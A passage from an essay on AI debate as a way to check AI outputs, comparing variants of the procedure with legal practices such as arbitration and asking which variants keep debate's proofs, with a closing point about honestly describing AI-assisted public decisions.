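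MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarizes Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's argument that people may trust the Habermas Machine because they misunderstand its design and think it more objective than it is. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports another objection, from Volpe, that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus. A critique in Communications of the ACM adds that people who deal only with a machine miss the friction that teaches them what others value. AI debate shares this last problem, since the people affected need not meet.

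### Whether the result is still debate

Someone could object that a procedure with planning software, stakeholder agents and a right to refuse questions is no longer debate. In training, the name hardly matters. Nobody has promised the debaters a hearing, and developers can use whatever produces accurate verdicts. But the mathematical proofs about debate depend on its rules, and they are an important reason to trust it on questions without known answers. Some of the changes keep more of those proofs than others:

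| Change | Nearest equivalent in law | Whether the proofs still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Debate complete packages | Fuller's tentative award | Yes, if the opponent can find a flaw or a better package |
| Let the opponent challenge a steady lean | A lawyer's closing argument about the whole case | Yes, with more work for the judge |
| Reward three or more debaters | Lawsuits with many parties | Not without new proofs |
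| Decline unstable arguments | A refusal to hear a case | Yes, the proof for prover-estimator debate relies on this |
| Check a plan made by other means | Review of a hospital's guidelines | Only for claims about the plan, not for the method that produced it |

The objection is stronger against the original hope for AI debate, which was to train systems that find good answers. If debate only checks packages, developers need another way to train systems to produce them. An opponent's objections could still provide part of that training, because repeatedly losing to better packages gives a system a training signal to propose better ones.

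Describing the procedure accurately also matters more in public decisions. A council that promises nurses a hearing on a new bus timetable and then lets AI agents negotiate on their behalf has not given them a hearing, even if the timetable is excellent. The council could reasonably use AI to draft the timetable and AI debate to look for faults, as long as it called this planning, let the nurses object to the draft and took responsibility for the decision. If it called the result an impartial verdict, it would be doing what Fuller criticized in arbitrators who mediate.
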